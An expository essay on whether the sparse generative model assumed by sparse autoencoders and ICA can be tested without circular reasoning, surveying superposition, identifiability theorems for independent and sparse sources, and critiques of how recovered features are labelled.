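# Can the assumption behind sparse feature recovery be tested without circularity?

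## Sparse mixtures, recovered features and the question of circularity

Sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA) break complicated measurements into simpler parts. In the textbook example of ICA, several microphones in a room each record a different blend of people talking at once, and the method separates the voices using only the recordings. Researchers have recently used sparse coding in much the same way on the inner workings of neural networks, hoping that the parts will be the concepts the network represents.

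In a noisy room, someone can check a recovered voice by walking up to the speaker, but there is no comparable way to check the features recovered from a network. Theorems guarantee that sparse feature recovery finds the true parts, but only for data produced by a particular kind of mixing. It is an open question whether anyone can establish that network data was produced this way without relying on the recovery methods themselves.

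### Activations and neurons

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, or vector, and outputs another, which is called the layer's activation for that input. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation for every token, often with a thousand entries or more. Just as a vector with three entries is a point in ordinary space, an activation with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where lengths, angles and directions work in the same way.

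Researchers can record all of these numbers, change them and watch what happens, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean. The obvious unit to start with is the neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses "neuron" to mean a single entry of an activation just after a layer's nonlinear step. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as certain neurons in early vision networks that respond to curves and little else. Many are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, and these are called polysemantic. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a classic vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

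The most influential explanation is from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They proposed that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being in French) than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, few of which are active at once. They call this superposition. To show that it can happen, they trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. In one case, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

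Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that they also appear when features have mutually perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, and that random starting weights can produce them even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

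### Why the axes can turn

Suppose that features are directions and that neurons are just the axes used to record activations. Take two features in a two-dimensional layer, one along each axis. An input with only the first feature gives the activation (1, 0). Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes the activation for the same input to roughly (0.71, 0.71), and each neuron now responds to both features. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it restores the original numbers. But someone who saw only the rotated activations would have no obvious way to tell which pair of directions corresponded to the features.

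This thought experiment can be carried out on part of a modern language model. A transformer, the standard design, has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each read and write passes through a matrix, so one can rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the matrices, and the network computes the same function in different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into all the relevant matrices. The model's prediction error, about 3.02 nats, rose by less than the ordinary difference between two training runs.

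They also found that, in a model with 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 that reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were wholly arbitrary. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. When they trained models with rotations built in between the layers and the stream, the pattern vanished from the stream and performance stayed the same. So training may favour some axes, but the network does not depend on them. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, likewise reports that transformers trained separately compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation.

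The algebra is short. Write an activation as x = Az, where the columns of A are directions and the entries of z are the amounts of each. For any rotation R,

x = Az = (AR⁻¹)(Rz).

The new directions AR⁻¹ with the new amounts Rz give exactly the same x, so neither reconstruction accuracy nor more data of the same kind can distinguish the two descriptions. To distinguish them, z must satisfy some further condition.

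A two-dimensional example shows how sparsity can help identify the true directions. Suppose each data point combines two directions in varying amounts. If the amounts follow independent Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions of equal spread, the data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so its shape doesn't reveal the directions. If one amount is usually zero whenever the other is not, the data form a cross whose arms point along the true directions. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) explains intuitively that sparsity helps because most rotations of a sparse description make it dense. With a thousand dimensions and several thousand possible directions, we can't see the cross on a flat plot, and the search for its arms starts by assuming that they exist.

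### What the sparse generative model claims

The sparse generative model is the assumption that every activation in a data set is a weighted sum of a few directions from one fixed, larger set. It is written x = Az, where x is the activation, the matrix A is the dictionary, each column of A is a direction, called an atom, and each entry of z is a weight, called a source. Most sources are zero for any given input. Real data never fit exactly, so in practice the model allows a small remainder. The assumption combines several claims, and data could satisfy some of them but not others.

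The assumption is that features add. If one atom stands for French and another for a question, the activation for a question in French is the sum of the two, each multiplied by its strength. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text; only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. Each feature also has to lie along a single line, with one number for its strength. Shi and colleagues cite representations of the days of the week, months and years that lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, which a single atom cannot describe. That interpretation is disputed, because several correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when a layer compresses them.

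The dictionary has to be the same for every input. If French had one direction in legal documents and another in recipes, no single column of A would be the atom for French. A large enough dictionary could still fit the data by using a separate column for each direction, so a good fit would not show that the assumption had failed.

The assumption is that only a few sources are active at once. It matters most when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the data have dimensions. In that case, even if A is known exactly, infinitely many values of z give the same x, and sparsity is used to choose among them. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If only one feature is on, the sign of h shows which. If both are on, they cancel, and h is 0, just as it is when both are off. When the features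 are independent and each is on 1% of the time, a simple decoder accounts for 99% of the variation in each, but this drops to 57% when each is on 30% of the time.

The sources must also vary at least somewhat independently of one another. ICA assumes the strongest form of this, full statistical independence, where the value of one source carries no information about the rest. Sparse coding requires less independence, but still some. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction-based method can reliably separate them without further assumptions, since one atom pointing along their sum can represent both.

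Finally, the atoms must be distinct enough. The usual measure is coherence, the largest overlap (in absolute value) between any two atoms of unit length. If the coherence multiplied by the number of active sources is small enough, no small group of wrong atoms can add up to a right one. Wide angles alone do not guarantee this. Three atoms in a plane at 120 degrees to one another are as far apart as three directions can be, but if all three are equally active they sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when nothing is active.

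### Two methods that use the model

ICA starts by centring the data and transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This leaves only a rotation to find, and ICA looks for the one that makes the components as independent as possible. In practice this often means making them as far from Gaussian as possible, because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, and unmixing should reverse that. ICA therefore requires that at most one source be Gaussian. Conventional ICA also returns no more components than the data have dimensions, which rules it out for a layer in superposition.

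The usual tool for language models is therefore the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on stored activations. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector z, commonly by

z = ReLU(Wₑx + c),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_d z + b. Training adjusts all the weights to make

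‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

small on average. The left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries of z and so penalises activity, with λ setting the price. Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few entries. Either way the columns of W_d are the candidate atoms, and a column together with its pattern of activity is a recovered feature.

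In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and extracted many features that people could interpret, more than 4,000 from a layer of 512 neurons according to Anthropic's companion page of the same name. Later dictionaries are far bigger. One for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, of which about 12 million are ever active. But the researcher sets the width of the dictionary before training, so a dictionary with 30 million entries is no evidence that the network has 30 million features.

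Most of the generative model's assumptions are visible in the SAE's formulas. The decoder can only add weighted columns, and it uses the same columns for every input. The penalty, or the limit on active entries, makes the code sparse. An SAE has no built-in check for whether the data are suitable. As Shi and colleagues observe, it still returns a reconstruction when the features violate the assumptions.

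### Agreeing and being right

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its hidden quantities would always produce different data, so that unlimited data would determine those values. The model x = Az can be identified at most up to the order and scale of its atoms, because reordering the atoms along with their sources, or doubling an atom's length while halving its source, leaves x unchanged. These ambiguities are harmless, but even this limited uniqueness holds only for data that satisfy the model.

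In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two historical senses of "identifiability". A method has statistical identifiability if separate runs reach the same answer. In their definition, any two solutions that minimise the training loss must match, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation and within a tolerance ε. A method has structural identifiability if every solution matches a particular hidden part of the process that generated the data. They trace the structural sense to econometrics around 1950, where the definition assumed that the true process was one of those the model allowed.

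The difference between statistical and structural identifiability is like the difference between clocks that agree and clocks that are right. Two clocks set by the same wrong signal can agree to the second and both be an hour slow, and adding ten more set by that signal would not help. Comparing the clocks can show that they are consistent, but checking whether they are right requires some other reference, such as the sun at noon. Correct clocks must agree, and structural identifiability likewise implies statistical identifiability.

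Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given enough data, every analyst who fits a line will get y = x − 1/6, even though the curve has no constant slope. This is the straight line closest to the curve, and it may be useful for some purposes, but the analysts' agreement is not evidence that the true relationship is linear.

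ICA is a harder case. If the data did not arise by linear mixing of independent sources, there may be no linear decomposition into independent components, in which case the guarantee that all runs find the same one is empty. The known theorems therefore offer hardly any assurance of consistency unless we already assume the model is correct.

### The question in three steps

The question of circularity arises when researchers assume sparsity to recover features, then use those features as evidence for the assumption. If activations are sparse mixtures of the right sort, a suitable method will provably recover their sources. But the form and training objective of the methods researchers choose impose a sparse mixture on any input. These methods return sparse features, many of them easy to label, and researchers cite them as evidence that the network's activations were sparse mixtures to begin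 with.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts how SAEs grew out of the superposition hypothesis, and adds that the toy models behind the hypothesis themselves assume linear features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to measure superposition, on the grounds that if networks truly employ superposition, SAEs should recover the underlying features. It also cites work in which SAE features causally affect a network's behaviour, and takes this to suggest that they capture genuine structure. The causal evidence strengthens the argument because fitting the dictionary does not involve intervening on the network. Without that evidence, the argument would be circular, because the paper would be measuring superposition with features it trusts only on the assumption that superposition occurs.

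Critics of the assumption can mean that a result is conditional on it, that it is untested, or that the support for it is circular. A carpenter's use of Pythagoras' theorem illustrates the difference. The theorem is conditional because it holds for right-angled triangles, and this is not a fault. If nobody has measured the corner of a particular roof, the assumption that it is a right angle is untested, though it may well be true and could be checked in a minute. If the carpenter draws the roof with software that can only draw right angles, and then uses the drawing as proof that the corner is square, the support is circular because the drawing would have looked the same whatever the roof was like.

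All recovery theorems for sparse mixtures are conditional. Shi and colleagues point out that to apply one to a network, either its assumptions must hold or a further result must cover their violation. A recognisable label on a feature provides neither. Whether an assumption is merely untested or is supported only by circular reasoning depends on what its defenders cite, and the answer can differ from one claim to the next. Linear addition has some support that is independent of SAEs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues cite the well-known finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", though they note that the result has its critics. Such arithmetic is evidence about whether features add, but not about how many atoms there are, how few are active at a time or whether their sources vary freely.

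## What the recovery theorems prove and what they take as given

The two main families of recovery theorems are ICA theorems, which assume that the sources are independent, and sparse-coding theorems, which assume that the sources are mostly zero. Both show that the data have only one decomposition of the required kind, apart from harmless changes of order and scale. Recent theorems about SAEs also address whether training finds that decomposition, and they need more assumptions to do so.

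### The theorem for independent sources

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved that ICA has a unique solution under certain conditions. The theorem assumes that the data are x = Az, with as many sources z as dimensions, and that A is invertible, so mixing loses no information. It also assumes that the sources are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. Any linear transformation of x with independent outputs then returns the original sources, up to order, sign and scale. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state the theorem as an "if and only if", which means that uniqueness always fails with two Gaussian sources.

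The proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of 1953. Under this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent quantities are independent of each other, every quantity that appears in both must be Gaussian.

Suppose an analyst finds an invertible transformation of x with independent outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the true sources. A non-Gaussian source cannot appear in two outputs because, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, it would then have to be Gaussian. The one Gaussian source cannot appear in two outputs either, because the outputs would share only that source and so be correlated. Therefore each source appears in exactly one output, and because the transformation is invertible, each output contains exactly one source. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) proves that under these conditions, checking the outputs for independence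 two at a time is enough once the data have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance.

A calculation with two sources shows what an ICA algorithm can use to find the answer. Excess kurtosis measures how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is. For a quantity s with mean zero and variance one, it is the average of s⁴ minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if independent sources of this kind have excess kurtoses κ₁, κ₂ and so on, and the squares of the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one, then the weighted sum has excess kurtosis

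w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + …

Take two sources with the same excess kurtosis κ, and look at the data along a line at angle θ to the first source. The weights are cos θ and sin θ, so the excess kurtosis along that line is

κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The bracket equals 1 when the line points along either source and falls to ½ halfway between them. The table gives the result for three kinds of source. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and researchers often use it to model sparse sources. The uniform distribution is flat.

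| Angle from the first source | Laplace sources | Uniform sources | Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 2.25 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

An algorithm that turns the line until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible will stop at one of the Laplace sources. It will also stop at one of the uniform sources, which are not sparse. The ICA theorem requires the sources to be independent and non-Gaussian, so a successful run of ICA is not evidence of sparsity. With Gaussian sources, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle, so the algorithm cannot find them.

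Kurtosis is only a convenient guide, and the theorem does not depend on it. Forré gives the example of a source that takes the values a and −a with probability p each and is otherwise zero, which has excess kurtosis (1 − 6p)/(2p). If the source is nonzero 1% of the time, its excess kurtosis is 97. If it is nonzero a third of the time, its excess kurtosis is exactly zero, even though a source with three possible values is not Gaussian. The theorem covers such sources, but an algorithm that relied only on kurtosis would miss them.

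*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies Comon's theorem to neural networks. It treats a network's internal vector as a mixture of concepts and proves that any transformation with independent outputs recovers them. The proof assumes that the concepts are independent and that there are as many of them as dimensions. But concepts in text are often correlated, and under superposition they outnumber the dimensions.

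Wang and Seigal allowed for more sources than dimensions. They proved that for almost every mixing matrix A with d rows, the data determine the atoms as long as there are at most d(d − 1)/2 of them, the sources are still independent, and at most one source is Gaussian. For a layer with 1,000 dimensions, that allows 499,500 atoms. But when the sources outnumber the dimensions, the theorem recovers only the atoms. The amount of each source in a particular activation stays undetermined because A no longer has an inverse.

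With more than d(d − 1)/2 atoms, a single Gaussian source can make the dictionary non-unique. Wang and Seigal take the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in two dimensions and construct independent sources, one of them Gaussian. The resulting data have exactly the same distribution as data from the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), so the two dictionaries cannot be told apart, however much data is available.

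### The theorem for sparse sources

Suppose that a dictionary has m atoms and that at most k of them are active in any sample. Even when the dictionary is known, the codes are unique only if different choices of at most k active atoms and their weights always produce different activations. This is the same as requiring every set of 2k atoms to be linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

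This condition can be stated as spark > 2k, where the spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The three atoms at 120 degrees in the earlier example have a spark of 3, because all three sum to zero but any two are independent. They satisfy the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

Finding the dictionary as well as the codes is harder. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same spark condition is enough, given sufficiently many and varied samples. If k = 1, every sample lies on a line along one atom, so one sample per atom reveals the whole dictionary. If k = 2, every sample lies in a plane that contains two atoms, so recovering the atoms requires identifying the planes first.

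With 10 atoms and k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, so there are 45 planes. Hillar and Sommer put 90 samples in each, or 4,050 in total. Suppose that a rival dictionary of 10 atoms also reproduces every sample using two atoms at a time. It has 45 planes of its own, so when it accounts for the 90 samples from one true plane, at least two of them must fall in the same rival plane. Two samples in different directions fix a plane, so the rival plane and the true plane are identical. This holds for all 45, and a lemma about how the planes intersect then shows that the atoms are identical too, up to order and scale. In general the number of samples is

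N = k · C(m, k)²,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m.

Fewer samples are needed if the strengths of the active atoms are random. In that case, k + 1 samples from each group of k atoms are enough with probability one, which comes to 135 samples in the small example. This count still grows very quickly. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms with 10 active has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups, and no data set will ever contain an example of each. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery from data sets of realistic size.

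Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, found that far fewer samples are enough when the dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions. If a fixed proportion of each code is zero and the samples are well spread, the number of samples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of atoms. They did not extend this result to overcomplete dictionaries, the case that matters for superposition.

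They also show how easily two decompositions can fit the same data. With three atoms in three dimensions and two active in each sample, every sample lies in one of three planes, which appear as three lines in cross-section. Three other lines can cross these at nine points, laid out like a distorted noughts-and-crosses board. If there is one sample at each crossing, the rows give one dictionary and the columns give another, and both reproduce all nine samples exactly. A fourth sample on any row would fit only the row dictionary. This arrangement refuted a uniqueness theorem published by other researchers.

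Cohen and Gillis are more critical of a theorem by Aharon and colleagues, which needs only k + 1 samples from each group of atoms. The theorem assumes that no k + 1 samples happen to fall in some other k-dimensional subspace. This condition is mild in practice, but they observe that it "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start". Hillar and Sommer avoid the condition by requiring more samples.

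### Noise and the wrong number of atoms

Real activations never fit a sparse model perfectly. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extended the theorem to data with bounded noise. They proved that any dictionary of the right size must be close to the true one if it reproduces the data to within the noise using at most k atoms per sample. The bound on the error in each atom is proportional to the noise. The constant of proportionality depends on the true dictionary and can be large if some small group of atoms is nearly linearly dependent.

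Their theorem also needs fewer samples in the example with 10 atoms and k = 2. They arrange the atoms in a circle and use only the 10 pairs of neighbours instead of all 45 pairs. With 46 samples per pair, the total is 460.

The researcher who fits an SAE has to guess the number of atoms, and Garfinkle and Hillar show that a modest overestimate does limited damage. For example, suppose 100 true atoms are laid out in a 10 by 10 square, and the active atoms in each sample always form a complete row or column. Given enough samples, a fitted dictionary of 110 atoms is certain to contain at least 90 of the true ones, to within the noise. The dictionary's size must still be limited, because a dictionary with as many atoms as there are samples can reproduce any data set by making each sample an atom, with only one atom active per sample.

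Garfinkle and Hillar note that after fitting a dictionary, a researcher can check whether the fitted atoms and codes meet the conditions of the theorem. If they do, any other equally sparse dictionary of that size that fits as well must be nearly the same. The check does not compare sparse descriptions with other kinds, such as those in which features lie on curved surfaces.

### What researchers have proved about sparse autoencoders

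The uniqueness theorems apply to any method that reconstructs the data with sparse codes, but they don't show whether an SAE will do so. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved what they believe is the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm.

The theorems first establish that the features are unique under five conditions on the data. The sources are never negative. Only a few are active in each sample, and that number stays fixed as the total number of features grows. When a feature is present, it is reasonably strong on average. The atoms are nearly perpendicular. Finally, with n features, each feature must be active in well under 1/√n of the samples where any other feature is active. With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%. Many pairs of concepts in ordinary text would break this limit. For example, a feature for Paris is likely to be active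 in far more than 1% of the passages that activate a feature for the Eiffel Tower.

The limit on co-occurrence matters in simulations as well as in the proof. With 256 features, the limit is about 6%, and the share of features that the SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached it.

In their uniqueness theorem, Chen and colleagues compare the true decomposition only with rivals that meet the same conditions. A decomposition that fits the data equally well but has features that often occur together does not count against uniqueness, because the theorem excludes it. The theorem also treats two dictionaries as equivalent if one splits a feature of the other into several similar pieces.

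The result about training also assumes that the entries of the true atoms are independent Gaussian random numbers and that no feature is very much rarer than the most common one. The proof uses a simplified SAE in which training adjusts only the weights, the biases are fixed at a negative value within a certain range, and the output is so small that the units learn without affecting one another. Under these conditions, with high probability, every true feature has at least one unit that points almost exactly along it after a fixed number of steps.

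Because of this simplification, the theorem requires far more units than features. With 384 features, three of them active per sample, and units that respond 1% of the time, it requires roughly 384 million units. In their simulations, which let the units interact, Chen and colleagues needed no more than about three times as many units as features, so the proof falls well short of explaining why training works. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the remaining units, so a researcher who knew that the true features were somewhere in the dictionary would still not know which units they were.

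Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the sparse generative model holds exactly, with independent, non-negative sources, and study an SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no bias or sparsity penalty. They find that it generally fails to recover the true sources unless these are extremely sparse.

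The problem is the encoder, which measures how far the activation overlaps with each atom and sets negative results to zero. If several atoms are active, each overlap includes interference from the others. In the earlier example of three atoms at 120 degrees, any two have an overlap of −½. If the true sources are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder computes 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3 for the first atom and zero for the other two, so it misses two of the three active features.

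No method could have recovered the sources in that example, because equal amounts of all three atoms cancel. But the encoder also fails where better methods would succeed. Suppose the sources are 0.7, 0.5 and 0. Someone who knew the atoms could recover these values exactly by finding the only non-negative combination of two atoms that gives the resulting activation. The encoder returns 0.45, 0.15 and 0 because the active sources interfere with each other. When only one source is active, there is no interference and the encoder is correct, which is why the SAE succeeds under extreme sparsity.

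Cui and colleagues also claim too much when they state that the true atoms, arranged in regular polygons like this triangle, minimise the SAE's reconstruction error at any sufficient width. Without a sparsity penalty, an SAE with two units per dimension can copy any activation perfectly, using one unit for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. On the triangle data, four such units reach zero error, which the three true atoms do not. So the prospects for recovery under their objective are worse than they describe, since the best solution may not contain the true atoms at all.

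Cui and colleagues' positive result is also narrow. For ReLU units, it requires that no two atoms have a positive overlap. A d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d such directions, so the guarantee covers at most twice as many features as dimensions. They still found, in a simulation well outside that range, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, that each SAE unit responded to fewer true features as the sources became sparser.

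*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can recover features poorly even when the data satisfy the sparse generative model by construction. The team generated 100,000 samples from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. They matched each atom of a trained SAE with a true atom and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. A standard SAE averaged 0.48. A variant that learns its features in a fixed order averaged 0.81 on the same data, with less than a third of the reconstruction error. The samples evidently contained much more information about the atoms than the standard SAE extracted.

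### Which assumptions anyone can check

The table sets out what each result requires.

| Result | Sources and samples | Dictionary | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comon | Independent sources, at most one Gaussian | Square and invertible | Outputs exactly independent |
| Hillar and Sommer | At most k active; many samples of varied groups; no noise | Any 2k atoms linearly independent | Exact reconstruction with k atoms per sample |
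| Garfinkle and Hillar | At most k active; many varied samples; bounded noise | No relevant group of atoms close to dependent | Reconstruction to within the noise with k atoms per sample |
| Chen and colleagues | Non-negative; few active; rare co-occurrence; similar frequencies | Nearly perpendicular atoms; random ones for the training result | Simplified training of a very wide SAE |
| Cui and colleagues (positive result) | Independent, non-negative, almost always zero | No positive overlaps between atoms | Smallest possible reconstruction error |

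A researcher can partly test the conditions on the dictionary by examining the fitted atoms. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large dictionaries. The usual substitute, as Wang, Quach and colleagues note, is coherence, the largest overlap between any two atoms. If the coherence multiplied by 2k − 1 is less than one, the spark must exceed 2k. Coherence is easy to compute, but this condition is very strict. With 20 active atoms, the coherence must be below about 0.026, and two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. A dictionary can therefore fail the coherence test and still have a large enough spark.

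More seriously, the theorems impose these conditions on the true atoms, but the researcher has only the fitted ones. The check is informative when the model holds and the fit is good, because the fitted atoms are then close to the true ones. If the model is false, the fitted atoms may be well spread out without corresponding to anything.

The conditions on the sources are harder to check because nobody observes the sources. The fitted codes can be measured instead, but the method has already shaped them. An SAE that keeps the 32 largest entries returns at most 32 active features for any input, including random noise, so counting active features cannot confirm that the true sources are sparse. The method controls co-occurrence less tightly, but counting how often two features occur together can also mislead. If two features often occur together, an SAE may merge them into one atom, and the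 fitted codes will then not show the co-occurrence that caused the merge.

ICA's independence assumption is a little easier to check. Its algorithms make the outputs as independent as they can, but the outputs may still be quite dependent, and a researcher can measure the dependence that remains. Heavy tails alone would not confirm the assumption, because they can arise without independent sources.

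Assumptions about optimisation concern whether the algorithm finds the solution the theorem describes. Synthetic data make this easy to test, because the experimenter knows the true atoms and the smallest achievable error. With a real network, a researcher can compare runs and prefer the one with the lowest error, but does not know how low the error could go.

Forré explains that ICA algorithms have a similar problem, because they cannot use the true distribution of each source and the user has to supply a guess. One popular choice amounts to assuming a peaked, heavy-tailed distribution with an excess kurtosis of 2. The guess need not be accurate, and Forré gives exact conditions under which the correct answer is still an attractor for the algorithm. But those conditions involve averages over the true sources, which the user cannot compute in advance.

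### What follows if the model is false

Each uniqueness theorem has the form "if M, then the answer is unique and true", where M is the theorem's full set of assumptions. The proof starts from M, so it gives no information about whether M holds. Users of the theorems often acknowledge this. For example, the 2025 paper *Estimation of Independent Component Analysis Systems* restates Comon's conditions and then assumes them for the rest of its analysis.

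The algorithms return a result even when M is false. ICA returns some transformation for almost any data, and if the data are Gaussian, chance irregularities in the sample determine which one. An SAE likewise returns a dictionary and a sparse code for whatever vectors it receives.

If a dictionary of a few thousand atoms reproduced a billion activations exactly, using only 20 atoms for each, the fit would show that the activations were sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. This would confirm the central assumption about the data, but not that the network uses those directions. In practice, SAEs trained on language models always leave some error. The theorems for noisy data assume that this error is noise around a sparse mixture, but it could also come from structure that no sparse mixture can describe.

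The theorems can also provide evidence against M. If two dictionaries of the same size reproduced the data perfectly with equally sparse codes but had different atoms, at least one of the theorems' assumptions would be false. Evidence for M is harder to get. Sparse, recognisable features support M only to the extent that a method would be less likely to return them if M were false, and a theorem that assumes M cannot show how likely that would be.

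## The charge that recovered features cannot support the assumption

The sceptic's strongest argument against treating recovered features as evidence for the sparse generative model has five steps.

1. Training that rewards sparse codes yields sparse codes from almost any data.
2. Researchers choose, name and score the resulting features by how well they fit the expected picture, in which each feature stands for one recognisable thing.
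3. Researchers would therefore probably report sparse, recognisable features whether or not the activations were sparse mixtures.
4. A finding supports an assumption only if it is more likely when the assumption is true than when it is false.
5. So the reported features give the assumption little or no support.

The principle about support follows from ordinary probability. Suppose a team would report such features 95% of the time if the assumption were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the assumption should then have about 51% after reading the report. If the second figure were 10%, the same report should raise their confidence to about 90%. So the argument depends on how often a team would report such features if the assumption were false. The sceptic's claims about training and labelling are reasons to think this would happen very often.

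### What each kind of SAE can find

The design of an SAE limits the features it can return. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out these limits for three common designs. In a standard ReLU SAE, a unit is active for every activation on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU, a variant that also silences weakly active units, has the same limitation. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of the code, so its units are active in wedge-shaped regions and can separate only concepts that lie at different angles. TopK also uses up to k units on every input, which suits the data only if every concept takes up the same number of dimensions.

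They tested this on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points scattered around a centre. In two dimensions, a straight line could separate a cluster far from the origin from all the others, but could not separate a cluster near the origin. They scored units by F1, which is 1 for a unit active for every point in a cluster and no others. A unit active for all of one cluster and all of two others of equal size would score 0.5. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on the far cluster, but never more than 0.5 on the near one. TopK did rather poorly on both.

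Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose units respond to activations near a stored point instead of activations along a direction. It scored 1 on both clusters.

Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of active units for the lowest-dimensional cluster as for the highest, while the other designs used more units for higher-dimensional clusters. The number of active units therefore carried some information about the data for ReLU, but none for TopK. TopK's error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k was greater than the cluster's dimension.

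*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary of the same work, compares the encoder to a filter that lets some geometries through and suppresses others. The comparison overstates the result for the near cluster. ReLU units did respond to that cluster, but they also responded to others.

SpaDE's success on the artificial data is unsurprising, because SpaDE assumes the geometry of a cluster, which is a set of points that lie close together. The team acknowledge this assumption and say they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. The experiments therefore show that each design has its own blind spots, but not how well SAEs handle superposition.

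The results on trained networks are more useful to the sceptic. On DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the most specific units for each of ten classes of photograph, and other units that responded to dogs' ears or fish fins. SAEs that look for directions have also found recognisable features in vision models, including one for barbers. But the two approaches differ on what a feature is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a method that treats concepts as directions rebuilds activations inside a cone that extends without limit, while one that treats them as points rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of those points. If both methods return features that people recognise, we cannot tell from recognition alone which account is correct.

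The low scores for ReLU complicate the sceptic's case, because they show that an SAE's features can fail a test. But in that experiment the team fixed the clusters before training. With a language model, researchers usually name a feature after looking at what activates it. If a unit responded to three clusters, they could name it after something the three had in common, and it would no longer score poorly.

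### Smith on the strong feature hypothesis

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) also criticises labelling. Lewis Smith, who wrote the essay in a personal capacity while working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions from the strong claim that they represent everything this way. He thinks the evidence for the weak claim is good. But finding many things represented as directions is not necessarily much evidence for the strong claim, just as finding many mammals that live on land does not show that all mammals do.

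Under the strong feature hypothesis, each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith points out that researchers who rank features by how interpretable they look are already assuming this. A program might use a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step. The variable has a definite job but does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at the inputs that made it large might see no pattern. A feature of this kind in a network would rank near the bottom for interpretability, however important it was.

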